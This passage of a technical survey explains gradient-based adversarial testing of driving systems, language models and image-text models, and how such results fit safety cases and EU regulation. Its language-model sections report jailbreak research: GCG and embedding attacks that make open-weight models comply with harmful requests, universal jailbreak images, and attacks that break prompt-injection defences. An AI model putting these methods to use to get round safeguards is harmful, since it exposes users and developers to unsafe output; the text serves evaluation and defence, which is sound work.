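| Camera, artificial raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera, JPEG compression | 0.35 | Steered too far at the three highest severities |
| Camera, high-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided at the highest severity, 96% of the way along |
| Lidar, random removal of points | 73.9% remained | Completed the route at the highest severity |
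| Lidar, impulse noise | 96.5% remained | Failed at all three severities |

The offline scores were of some use in predicting failures. For the camera, the rank correlation between offline error and failure rate on the car was 0.56, but none of the five worst combinations of disturbance and severity offline were among the five worst on the car. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw obstacles briefly vanish and reappear during the lidar runs. An average detection rate hides these brief losses, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

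The 119 runs on the car gave each combination roughly one run, so some mismatches may be luck, and the overall pattern is more convincing than any single row. Driving with artificial disturbances also didn't perfectly predict driving with real ones. The camera model completed its route with the strongest artificial raindrops but failed all three runs with real raindrops, though the real-raindrop test used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference. After retraining on artificially disturbed images, the model completed all three runs.

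### A small robot and a car driven from the cloud

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a small robot that uses a camera to follow a track. They used gradients to find the parts of the image that most affected the steering, but the disturbance was random noise in small circles. An evolutionary search moved and resized the circles to change the steering as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible, averaged over 51 representative images.

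In a simulator, a median of 70% of the best disturbances made the robot leave the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search. So even among disturbances selected for changing the output, about three in ten did not cause a failure.

Sohail and colleagues then tried 60 disturbances on the real robot and compared each result with two simulated runs. The robot failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulation predicted a failure, and in 28 of the 59 where it predicted a safe lap. A simulated failure was therefore strong evidence of a real one, but a simulated pass was right only about half the time. The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which probably caused some of the missed failures.

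In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) used FGSM and PGD on a system in which a small robot car sent its camera images to a remote computer, which detected objects and sent back driving commands. At the largest perturbation budget, PGD lowered the detector's recall (the share of real objects it found) from 0.68 to 0.15, and FGSM lowered it to 0.46.

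The car did miss stop signs in separate tests of the network connection, stopping at all three with a delay of 100 milliseconds and at none with 150. Al Islam and El-Wakeel conclude that network faults and attacks on perception make each other worse, but their results include no drive with FGSM or PGD images. The study therefore shows that the detector is fragile and that late commands are dangerous, but not how often a PGD error would have made this car miss a sign.

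### Choosing disturbances by what they do to the system

| Study | Use of gradients | Closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | To design the patterns on the signs | Simulated car |
| Al Islam and El-Wakeel | To make FGSM and PGD images | Only for network faults |
| Sohail and colleagues | To decide where to put random noise | Simulated and real robot |
| Sahu and colleagues | None from the driving models | Simulated car |
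| Lambertenghi and colleagues | None | Full-size car |

Model-level scores can overstate or understate the risk to the whole system. One attack often fooled a detector but caused no violations, while a disturbance that barely affected results on recorded data led to a crash. Understated risk is better documented for ordinary disturbances than for gradient attacks, because no one in these studies drove a full-size car under a gradient attack. The persistence example suggests that scores can understate the risk from gradient attacks too, since a few well-timed misses can be enough to make the system fail.

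Offline tests are still useful for screening. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five driving models and found that the one with the largest offline error also drove worst, while two that did well offline drove well. But those models were very different from each other, and identifying the most dangerous disturbance for a single model is harder.

A tester with full access can bring the gradient search closer to the system in a few steps:

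1. Define the failure in terms of the vehicle, such as stopping more than half a metre past the line.
2. Work out which frames can cause it, from the speed, the braking distance and the tracker's settings.
3. Search for one change that works across those frames, instead of a separate change for each. With $x_t$ for frame $t$, $y_t$ for its correct output, $A_t(\delta)$ for the way the change appears in that frame and $w_t$ for the frame's importance, the search becomes

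$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \sum_t w_t\ \text{loss}\big(\theta,\ x_t + A_t(\delta),\ y_t\big)$$

4. Run the candidates through the whole system in closed loop, and rank them by the failure defined in step 1.
5. Include some that scored low offline, or the test can never reveal the harmless-looking ones that cause crashes.
6. Repeat each run, with and without the change, because a single collision may be chance.

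For models that output driving commands, the loss can measure those commands directly. *UniAda* (2026) chooses input changes by their combined effect on steering and acceleration, and uses FGSM as one of its baselines. Such a loss is closer to the vehicle's behaviour than a detection score, but closed-loop runs are still needed. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models through corrupted text inputs, found that a deviation sometimes hid one kind of failure while causing another, so testers should record collisions, lane departures and missed signs separately.

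The planner and tracker usually contain hard yes-or-no decisions that gradients can't pass through, so the tester can use the weighted sum to propose changes and then refine them in the simulator with a gradient-free search. The tester needs to rerun the test after a change to the tracker or the brakes, even if the model stays the same, because gentler braking alone raised Wang and colleagues' result from 0% to 20%.

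## Gradient-based tests of language and image-text models

FGSM and PGD rely on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Words can't be changed this way, so testers of language models have had to adapt the gradient search or do without it. When a model accepts images as well as text, testers can use PGD on the images.

### Why a small step does not reach another word

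A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so backpropagation gives a gradient for every embedding. But only a limited set of embeddings corresponds to tokens, and a gradient step nearly always produces an embedding that matches none of them.

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and each word's embedding has only two numbers. The word "great" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2), and the gradient of the loss there is (−0.6, +0.3). A sign step of 0.05 moves the embedding to (0.95, 0.25) and should raise the loss by 0.045. No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "great", so turning the result back into text undoes the step.

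The gradient can still help to choose a replacement. With $g$ for the gradient, swapping one token for another should change the loss by about

$$g\cdot(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

where $e$ is a token's embedding.

| Replacement for "great" | Embedding | Estimated rise in loss | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.18 | Still positive |
| fine | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.39 | Still positive |
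| dull | (−0.8, 0.5) | 1.17 | Now negative |

"Dull" has the highest estimate, but it changes the review's meaning, so the model would be right to change its answer. Text has no equivalent of an image budget of 2 brightness levels, within which a tester can safely assume that the right answer stays the same.

A chatbot prompt often has no single right answer. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that failure depends on behaviour and context, as when a model leaks information or obeys an instruction planted in a document. The tester needs a person or another model to judge the output.

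### Ranking words with the gradient

The best-known gradient-guided text test is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from 2023. It uses estimates like those in the table to shortlist token replacements, runs the model on the shortlisted texts, keeps the best one and repeats. The estimates are rough because tokens are far apart, so most of the computation goes to testing candidates. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran GCG with about 500 forward passes for every backward pass in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

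*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) applies GCG to open-weight models and measures how often they comply with harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack success rate was 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% for the much larger GPT-OSS-20B. A cruder check of only how each response began gave 93.3% and 68.7% for the two small models, about 30 percentage points higher.

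The paper takes the 4.0% as a sign that larger models are more robust, probably because their loss is harder to optimise. But a harder optimisation problem could make the search miss failures that the model still has. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new open-box search algorithms and tried them on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a related model. The new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of held-out dangerous requests, while none of more than 30 existing methods got past 50%. The two papers used different requests, so the 80% doesn't replace the 4.0%, but a low GCG score is weak evidence of safety.

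A test can replace the perturbation budget with a requirement that the text look ordinary. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) limits how improbable the text may be, based on counts of short word sequences. Under this limit, most attacks succeeded less than half the time on safety-tuned models. GCG and a random search did best after the researchers adapted both to the limit. The random search uses no gradients, so open-box access gave no obvious advantage here.

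### Changing the embeddings themselves

A tester with full access can also feed altered embeddings directly into the model instead of text. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added embeddings to harmful requests and adjusted them with signed gradient steps, as in PGD, but didn't limit how far the embeddings could move. When they ran a separate search for each request, four open-weight models each complied with at least 99.4% of the requests at some point in the search. The main measure counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance, so nonsense could count too.

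Schwinn and colleagues also used the method to look for knowledge that a model was supposed to have lost. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about the books and searched for embeddings that would make the model begin its response with a chosen opening. The opening never contained the answer, so a correct answer had to come from the model. The attack recovered significantly more knowledge than simply asking the questions. Sampling many ordinary answers to the same question was also surprisingly effective, so some of the "forgotten" knowledge was available without altered embeddings.

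### Whether a vector-space failure should count

One objection to testing with embeddings is that users can't type them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) gives this as the usual reason for ignoring such tests, since closed models normally accept only text through an online service. Some embeddings that cause a failure may also be unlike any that text can produce.

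The failures also tend to stay with one model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this with two models that give the same output for every input but store information along different internal directions. Write the first model's output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. The second model's representation is a rotated copy, with its weights rotated to match. Any text that fools the first model fools the second. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the two outputs by

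$$w\cdot\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

where $Q$ is the rotation. If $w$ is (1, 0) and $\delta$ is (0.5, 0), the first output rises by 0.5. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is (0, 0.5) and the second output doesn't move.

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the ratio of the second effect to the first has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, which is about 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions. Real models aren't random rotations of each other, but Gupta and colleagues also found that embeddings optimised on one language model were mostly ineffective on others, except where the two models' representations were closely aligned.

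Vector-space failures may also be too easy to cause. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026), random noise added to the embeddings, without gradients, eventually drew unsafe responses from six open-weight models for every request in a standard benchmark. If every model fails on every request, a tester can't use the success rate to judge which model is safer.

For an open-weight model, the first objection mostly disappears, because anyone who downloads the weights can alter the embeddings. For a closed model, the best argument for counting these failures is that text tests miss things. Che and colleagues compare the approach to designing a building for several times its expected load. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After one of these, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 70% to 26%, about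 what guessing would give. The best text attack raised it only to 28%, but the best attack that tampered with the model's internals raised it to 66%. The knowledge was still there. (Tampering in this study includes retraining the weights, which was generally more effective than altering embeddings.)

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering predicts how vulnerable a model is to text attacks. Across 65 versions of the model, attacks on the embeddings and on a hidden layer tended to work better on the versions where text attacks also worked better. The correlations were weaker for a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. They found no clear correlation in a separate set of nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, but this may just be because the set was small.

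Sending harmful requests unaltered can screen models faster than embedding attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six text attacks on 33 open-weight models, which took an average of 1,731 seconds per request. An embedding attack took about 5 seconds, and sending the request unaltered took about one. Across model families, the unaltered requests ranked the models best, with a rank correlation of 0.94 with the six attacks combined, compared with at most 0.90 for the embedding attack. The embedding attack ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests, because robust models rarely comply with an unaltered request and a small sample may contain no failures.

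It seems right to count a vector-space failure in full when the weights are public. For a closed model, a tester should report such a failure separately, as evidence of what the model can still produce, and then look for text that has the same effect. The evidence is strongest when the output contains something the search did not supply, as in the Harry Potter test.

### Comparison with people and trained attackers

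PGD finds errors on images far better than any person could, but people still have the advantage on text, at least in the most direct comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). They chose from gradient search, reinforcement learning, a genetic search over text, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences' designers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

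Gradient search did nearly as well as reinforcement learning where Nasr and colleagues report both. Against a defence that adds an optimised safety prompt, gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. They still consider gradient methods for text unreliable, because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

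On a selected subset of scenarios, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it. This is a fair measure of whether a defence holds, but it doesn't show that a typical human tester does better than the program.

Models trained to write attacks need no gradients from the model under test, so outsiders can use them on closed models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained small open-weight models this way, and their attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 between 69.5% and 91.0% of the time, depending on the attacker and the benchmark. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares a larger trained attacker with human testers on prompt injections, and cautions that its result does not make the attacker universally better than people. Neither paper directly compares trained attackers with gradient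 search, so the size of any advantage is unknown. But a developer who ran only GCG would leave out the methods that have recently found the most failures.

### PGD on models that accept images

An image-text model turns a picture into embeddings and passes them to a language model along with the text. The pixels are continuous and the path from pixels to output is differentiable, so PGD works directly on the image. The tester can save the result as an ordinary image file, which a user could upload, unlike altered embeddings.

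Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used gradients to search for a single image that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. The search succeeded on every open-weight model they attacked, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. A model that refuses a harmful request in text can therefore still comply when the request comes with such an image.

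### UnsafeBench

Image safety classifiers, which flag violent, sexual or hateful pictures, are closer to the classifiers that FGSM and PGD were developed for. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested seven of them with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. PGD and DeepFool ran for up to 100 steps. Each test started from 500 images that the classifier had classified correctly, and the researchers repeated it with three random samples.

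The table gives the share of images still classified correctly. The last two classifiers are general image-text models given a written instruction to judge the picture.

| Classifier | Real images: FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | AI-generated images: FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| MultiHeaded | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 47.4% | 0.1% | 15.7% |
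| SD_Filter | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| NSFW_Detector | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| NudeNet | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| LLaVA | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 46.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 32.4% |

PGD made the five conventional classifiers misclassify almost every image. The paper's averages don't show this because they include random noise, which hardly affected any classifier. SD_Filter averages 41.3% on real images, although it classified none of them correctly under PGD. Robust accuracy over all images would be even lower.

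Qu and colleagues conclude that the image-text models are more robust. That may be true, but DeepFool succeeded against these models on many more images than PGD did, which suggests that PGD was weaker than it could have been. The models answer in sentences, which a separate language model classifies as "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". The attack pushed the image-text model towards a chosen sentence, so its loss did not directly measure the final verdict.

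The same doubt applies to PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on their labelled images. It kept 92.6% accuracy under PGD on their test set and 88.6% on an outside set of AI-generated images. It was trained on ordinary labelled images, not adversarial examples, and robustness this high is unusual without adversarial training, so the result should be put through the checks on masked gradients. GPT-4V was the most accurate classifier overall on unaltered images, but they could not include it in the robustness test because its gradients aren't available.

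### From open-weight models to closed ones

An outside tester can use open-weight models as substitutes for a closed one, but how well this works depends heavily on the kind of failure.

Schaeffer and colleagues' images rarely transferred to other models. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. Transfer was partial when the target differed from the attacked model only in some extra training data. The target's harmfulness score then rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image acts like a change to the internal representation in these models, which would explain why it rarely transfers. Text attacks transferred better in their tests, although a single attack could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time on models it had not been optimised for.

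*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports more transfer with images optimised on the open-weight Qwen-VL, at a budget of 32/255. On average, these images drew unsafe responses from three models that are now old: 17.0% of the time from GPT-4o, 29.6% from Claude 3.5 and 34.8% from Gemini 1.5.

Making a closed model misdescribe a picture is easier. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe the general approach, which is to alter one image until several open image encoders represent it much as they would a different image. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), a method of this kind succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The attacks probably transfer because the models share features,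 as separately trained classifiers do. Such a perception error could matter a great deal to someone who relies on the description, but it does not show that the model would comply with a harmful request.

A closed model can score well because the attack was weak. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older methods scored 0% on six closed models when success required a similarity of 0.9 between the model's description and the target. A looser threshold would hardly have helped, since their average similarity never exceeded 0.06. Results also depend on which open-weight models the attack is built on, and how many. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of shopping agents, attack success on GPT-4o rose from 13–16% with one open-weight model to 41% with two, but only to 45% with four. *Reorienting Adversarial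 Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack that transfers well from one model to another may not transfer well in the opposite direction.

An outside tester can therefore use open-weight models to find failures in a closed one, but can't infer much from finding none.

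## What the results can prove in a safety case

A developer who cites a gradient attack result in a safety case has to state exactly how much the result proves. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless shuttle, the main claim might be that it reliably stops at stop signs on one route in daylight. Narrower claims about the detector, tracker and brakes support that claim, and test results support the narrower claims.

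### What one error disproves

Suppose a developer claims that no change of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel makes a classifier misread a particular photograph of a stop sign. A single adversarial example disproves the claim if the product makes the same mistake, which the tester has to check on the product's own hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports inputs that broke a requirement on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently.

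Claims about a share of images take more than one counterexample to disprove. If the developer claims that at least 95% of stop-sign photographs withstand such changes, an attack on 1,000 random photographs has to succeed on about 63 before the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

A search that finds no errors settles neither claim. The 2025 competition included a benchmark in which every task contains an error, and the benchmark's makers deliberately hid some of the errors from PGD. Gradient masking can hide errors by accident in a network such as a road-sign classifier. A failed search is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence if the tester has ruled out the known causes of false passes.

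### Attacks, proofs, certificates and samples

Other methods can give guarantees that an attack can't, at a price.

| Method | What a good result establishes | Inputs covered | Typical cost | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | This search found no error | The points the search visited | One to several thousand gradient computations per image | Any differentiable model |
| Formal verification | No error exists | Every point within the budget around one input | Seconds to minutes per input, or far longer | Mostly up to a few million weights |
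| Randomised smoothing | A majority vote over noisy copies can't change, with a stated confidence | Every point within an L2 distance of one input | Often around 100,000 model runs per image | Any, but the product must use the vote |
| Random sampling | The error rate is below a limit, with a stated confidence | The distribution that the tester sampled | About 3/p error-free trials for a limit of p | Any |

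**Formal verification** computes limits on what the network can output anywhere within the budget. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, finds the lowest and highest value that each part of the calculation can take and combines them. The two-input model from the explanation of PGD shows how it works. Its margin was

$$m(u,v) = 1 - u - 0.2v + 1.5uv$$

and a positive margin means a correct answer. With a budget of 0.54, the last three terms can fall to −0.54, −0.108 and −0.437, so the margin can't be lower than −0.085. That limit is below zero, and the method can't certify the model. Yet the model is robust at this budget. The three lowest values can't occur together, because one needs $v$ to be 0.54 and the others together need it to be −0.54. The true lowest margin is 0.131.

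A verifier that stops here is called incomplete. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that such a verifier fails to certify some robust inputs, so its score understates the model's robustness. A complete verifier continues by splitting the region into pieces. Splitting this region where $u$ and $v$ change sign gives four pieces, with lower limits of 0.02, 0.35, 0.45 and 1. All four limits are positive, which completes the proof.

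In a real network, the verifier often splits on whether a unit is on or off. With 50 undecided units, there could be 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Complete verifiers give exact answers, but their running time can grow exponentially, while incomplete verifiers are faster but approximate (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*).

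The competition gives an idea of what is practical. The image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, and the tools had 100 seconds per image. The largest network, VGG16, had 138 million weights, but the number of pixels that could change ranged from one to all of them, depending on the task. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,493 and finding an error in 1,082.

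Some of the verified regions are very small, such as a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre in one benchmark. Others are large enough to matter in use, such as those covered by the requirements for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but these networks have only five inputs and 300 units each. A text classifier verified in the competition had about 4,000 weights and took sentence embeddings as input, so a proof about it doesn't cover the much larger language model that produced them.

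*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. A developer who chooses the network that does best under PGD may therefore choose one that nobody can verify. Certified training avoids this by lowering an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the resulting networks are less accurate on ordinary images. Both De Palma and Melis et al. recover some of that accuracy by having the network learn from an adversarially trained one.

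**Randomised smoothing** replaces the classifier with a vote. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, no change with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used to predict the distance to the nearest error. For an ordinary network it is only a prediction, because it assumes a flat boundary. For the vote it is a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

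The tester has to estimate $p$ from a sample of votes, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is 3.8 times $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 64 brightness levels, $R$ is 0.95 on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1.

De Palma notes that smoothing is most effective for L2 budgets. Small changes to every value in an image can add up to a large L2 norm. For example, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of 12.2. To cover that with 100,000 votes, the noise would need a standard deviation of more than three times the whole brightness range, which would make the photograph unrecognisable. The vote also has to run in the product, so a camera taking 20 frames a second would need 20,000 model runs a second for even 1,000 votes per frame.

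Random sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many trials to show that errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure. The result holds only if the sample matches the operational profile and nobody chooses the inputs to cause errors.

### Bracketing the true figure

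An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a verifier gives a lower bound. If a tester runs both on the same 1,000 photographs with the same perturbation budget, the model's robust accuracy on those photographs lies between the two results.

| Result | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 100 |
| Right at first, but the attack found an error | 250 |
| Verifier proved that no error exists | 480 |
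| Neither found an error nor proved there is none | 170 |

The true robust accuracy on these photographs is at least 48%, because the verifier proved 480 of them robust. It is at most 65%, because the model fails on 350. If the requirement is 60%, the tester can't yet give a verdict. If a stronger attack fooled the model on 60 of the undecided photographs, the upper limit would fall to 59% and the model would fail. If the verifier ran longer and proved another 130 robust, the lower limit would rise to 61% and the model would pass.

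These limits apply only to the 1,000 photographs. If the photographs are a random sample of what the product will see, sampling error widens the limits by about three percentage points at each end, to roughly 45% and 68%.

Running both methods also helps catch bugs. Accuracy under attack should never be lower than certified accuracy. If it is, either the attack changed the input more than the certificate allows for or the proof is wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses AutoAttack to check its certificates this way.

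Attacks and verifiers can leave many inputs undecided. For one benchmark in the 2025 competition, the task organisers removed every image that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a basic verifier could easily certify. Enough images remained to pick 100 for each of two small networks, at a perturbation budget of only one brightness level.

### What the law requires

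Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines by product and use. Two of the requirements on the European Commission's *Article 15* page bear on gradient tests. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in themselves or their surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". Developers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

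The article covers natural faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, but PGD tests tend to mix the two. A developer who relies on a PGD result should therefore say which paragraph the result supports, because a test with a perturbation budget based on sensor noise provides little evidence about attackers. The article doesn't name an attack, a budget or a pass mark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2024) compares these provisions with machine-learning research and finds shortcomings in them.

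Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A system that conforms to the official "harmonised" standards will count as complying with the matching parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update. It covers quality management, so developers still have no harmonised standard for showing robustness.

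Cars are mostly outside this regime. Vehicle rules are in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's provisions, not including Article 15, apply to products in that section. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B too, but the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

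### What standards and guidance ask for

For road vehicles, the closest document is ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on safety and AI. It contains requirements, worded with "shall", but they bind only a company that claims to follow it or has agreed to in a contract. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of them for BSI, the British standards body. Among other things, developers must:

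- provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and grounds for confidence that it has no unintended functions;
- give every test case for a component a pass or fail criterion;
- test both the separate components and the integrated system;
- report any part of the input space where the system doesn't meet its requirements.

None of the requirements that Hawkins restates mentions gradient attacks, but a PGD test could contribute to the first and last by exposing unintended behaviour and the conditions in which it occurs.

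Hawkins then works through an illustrative example in which a detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. He turns these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the detector must maintain in rain, fog, glare, darkness and partial obstruction. The verification uses DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification, and the chosen model meets the target up to a haze level of 0.5.

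The haze test is a good example of a perturbation budget based on the product's surroundings. The 95% target is weaker than it looks if the tester pools frames from many signs. If each of twenty signs appears in the same number of frames, a detector would meet the target by detecting nineteen of them in every frame where they appear and always missing the twentieth. The safety case would need a separate limit on signs that the detector misses for several frames in a row.

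The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns government test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. One reason is that small changes in the input can affect a model's output, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook recommends using formal methods alongside physical testing and involving testers early in development.

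*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is voluntary guidance and sets no pass mark, but a safety case can use its vocabulary to describe the kind of attacker assumed in a test. ETSI's report on testing methods is also guidance.

### Who can run the test

A carmaker that buys a sealed camera unit usually can't compute the model's gradients, and neither can an outside assessor unless a contract or a law gives access. The guidebook has sections on contracting and visibility into models. A buyer has the most leverage before signing, when it can still ask for the weights or for the right to run tests on the supplier's premises.

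EU law gives some authorities stronger powers. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order operators to provide access to the AI systems it supervises directly, and can appoint independent experts and auditors. The amendment does not specify access to weights. Under Annex VII of the Act, an independent assessment body can request access to the trained model and its parameters, including its weights, for systems it has to examine, but only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

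An assessor without the weights can still check the errors a developer reports by running the developer's altered images through the product. A reported pass is much harder to check, because the assessor would have to repeat the search for errors. Similarly, the verification competition requires a tool that reports an error to supply the input that causes it, but doesn't yet require a tool that reports a proof to supply the proof. Kaulen and colleagues hope to require that eventually.

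An assessor can also search without gradients, but it takes much more work. Estimating one input gradient by changing one value at a time takes 150,529 queries for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, whereas open-box access gives the gradient in one backward pass. A 100-step attack would need about 15 million queries, or nearly six days for one photograph at 30 queries a second. Square Attack and substitute models need far fewer queries, but when they fail, the assessor can't tell whether the model is robust or the search was too weak. If the unit accepts images only through its lens, the smallest changes may not reach the model.

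SobolBox, a closed-box tool in the 2025 competition, shows how unreliable a pass can be. It samples a network's inputs, refines the most extreme outputs, and may then report that no error exists. Its developer calls this verdict high-confidence but unsound. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance for rounding, they counted 437 of its results as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample, and 1,057 as correct. They found no incorrect results from α,β-CROWN, which uses the network's internals. SobolBox is only one tool, and better closed-box searches exist, but an assessor should treat a closed-box pass as weaker evidence than an open-box one.

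### A sample argument

Here is how a developer might use a PGD result in the safety case for the shuttle. The figures are invented.

1. The claim is that on its approved route in daylight, the shuttle fails to stop at fewer than one stop sign in 1,000.
2. In 3,000 randomly chosen approaches to stop signs, the shuttle stopped every time. If future approaches are like these, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.
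3. The developer took one photograph from each of 1,000 of these approaches. The classifier read all of them correctly. PGD and AutoAttack, with full access and a budget of 2 brightness levels based on measured camera noise, found errors near 31 of them. The attacks passed the checks for masked gradients.
4. Engineers applied each of the 31 changes throughout a simulated approach, ten times each, and the shuttle stopped every time.
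5. The developer records the 31 errors as known weaknesses. Others may exist near the remaining 969 photographs. The search did not cover fog, stickers or larger changes, which the safety case addresses separately.
6. If the classifier, camera, tracker or brakes change, the developer repeats the affected tests.

The claim about the failure rate depends on the second step, which doesn't involve PGD. The attack finds weaknesses that random driving would probably not have revealed, which can then be tested on the whole system. It also provides some evidence that errors within the budget are uncommon for this classifier, since an ordinary undefended network often fails near almost every image.

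The overclaimed version is shorter:

> PGD, the standard benchmark attack, made the classifier misread only 31 of 1,000 photographs. The classifier is therefore 96.9% robust to adversarial attacks. It will read at least 96.9% of stop signs correctly, so the shuttle is safe on this route.
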